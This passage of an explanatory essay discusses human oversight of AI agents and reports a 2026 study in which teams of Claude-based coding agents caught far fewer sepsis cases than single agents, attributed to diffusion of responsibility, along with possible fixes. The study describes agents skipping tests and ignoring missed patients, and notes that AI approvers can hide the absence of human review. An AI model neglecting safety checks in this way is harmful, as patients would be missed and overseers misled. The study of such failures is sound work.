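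The Board's claim is much weaker if supervision means that somebody could notice a mistake and stop it in time. In Feng and colleagues' scheme, an agent's "user" can be another AI. A level 4 agent might therefore get every approval from software, and a manager couldn't tell from the word "approver" whether any person had seen the work. Anthropic advised against requiring people to approve every action and wanted rules to focus on whether people can monitor agents and intervene effectively, which seems sensible here.

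### Does coordination still matter among capable agents?

If capable agents coordinated well without special support, designers could worry less about interdependence between them. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether a team of agents behaves as safely as one agent running the same model. Each team had an AI project manager and eight AI coders. The manager divided the job into eight parts, and in the basic version the coders couldn't message one another.

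In one task, the agents built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so even perfect software would have to treat 27 people:

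$$\frac{27 \times 4{,}000 + 73 \times 500}{100} = 1{,}445$$

The agents therefore had to sacrifice one goal or compromise on both. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, teams caught roughly 17 fewer of the 28 sepsis cases than a single agent did, a gap of about 59 percentage points. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but about 5 and 1 with the two less capable models.

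Greater capability didn't always widen the gap. When the agents built a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had a gap of 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A developer couldn't have predicted either team result from the model's capability or from tests of a single agent.

Srinivasan and colleagues attributed much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished software, notice that it was missing patients or try to fix it. Across all five models, the single agent's average advantage was 24 points. Statistically adjusting for these three behaviors reduced it to 4 points, so they accounted for about 84% of it. This is weaker evidence of a cause than the comparison between teams and single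 agents, because the researchers didn't assign the behaviors at random. The link was also less clear for the recommender.

A group chat improved some teams but not others, and having team members review one another's work was no more reliable. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a document stating the safety requirements for the whole system and to make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file.

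This supports coactive design's idea that a team needs more than capable members. It also shows why designers need to add authority to the interdependence table, which rates only ability. All eight coders ran on the same model, so the table would probably have shown all of them as able to test the finished software, but the teams needed one of them to have that job.

In the sepsis result, a higher safety score can simply reflect more spending, since software that treated every patient would catch every case. Srinivasan and colleagues used the single agent's compromise as their standard, but a hospital might prefer a different one. They also tested only Claude models. Even so, the same model made very different choices depending on how the researchers organized the work, which a single autonomy level for the agents would not have shown.
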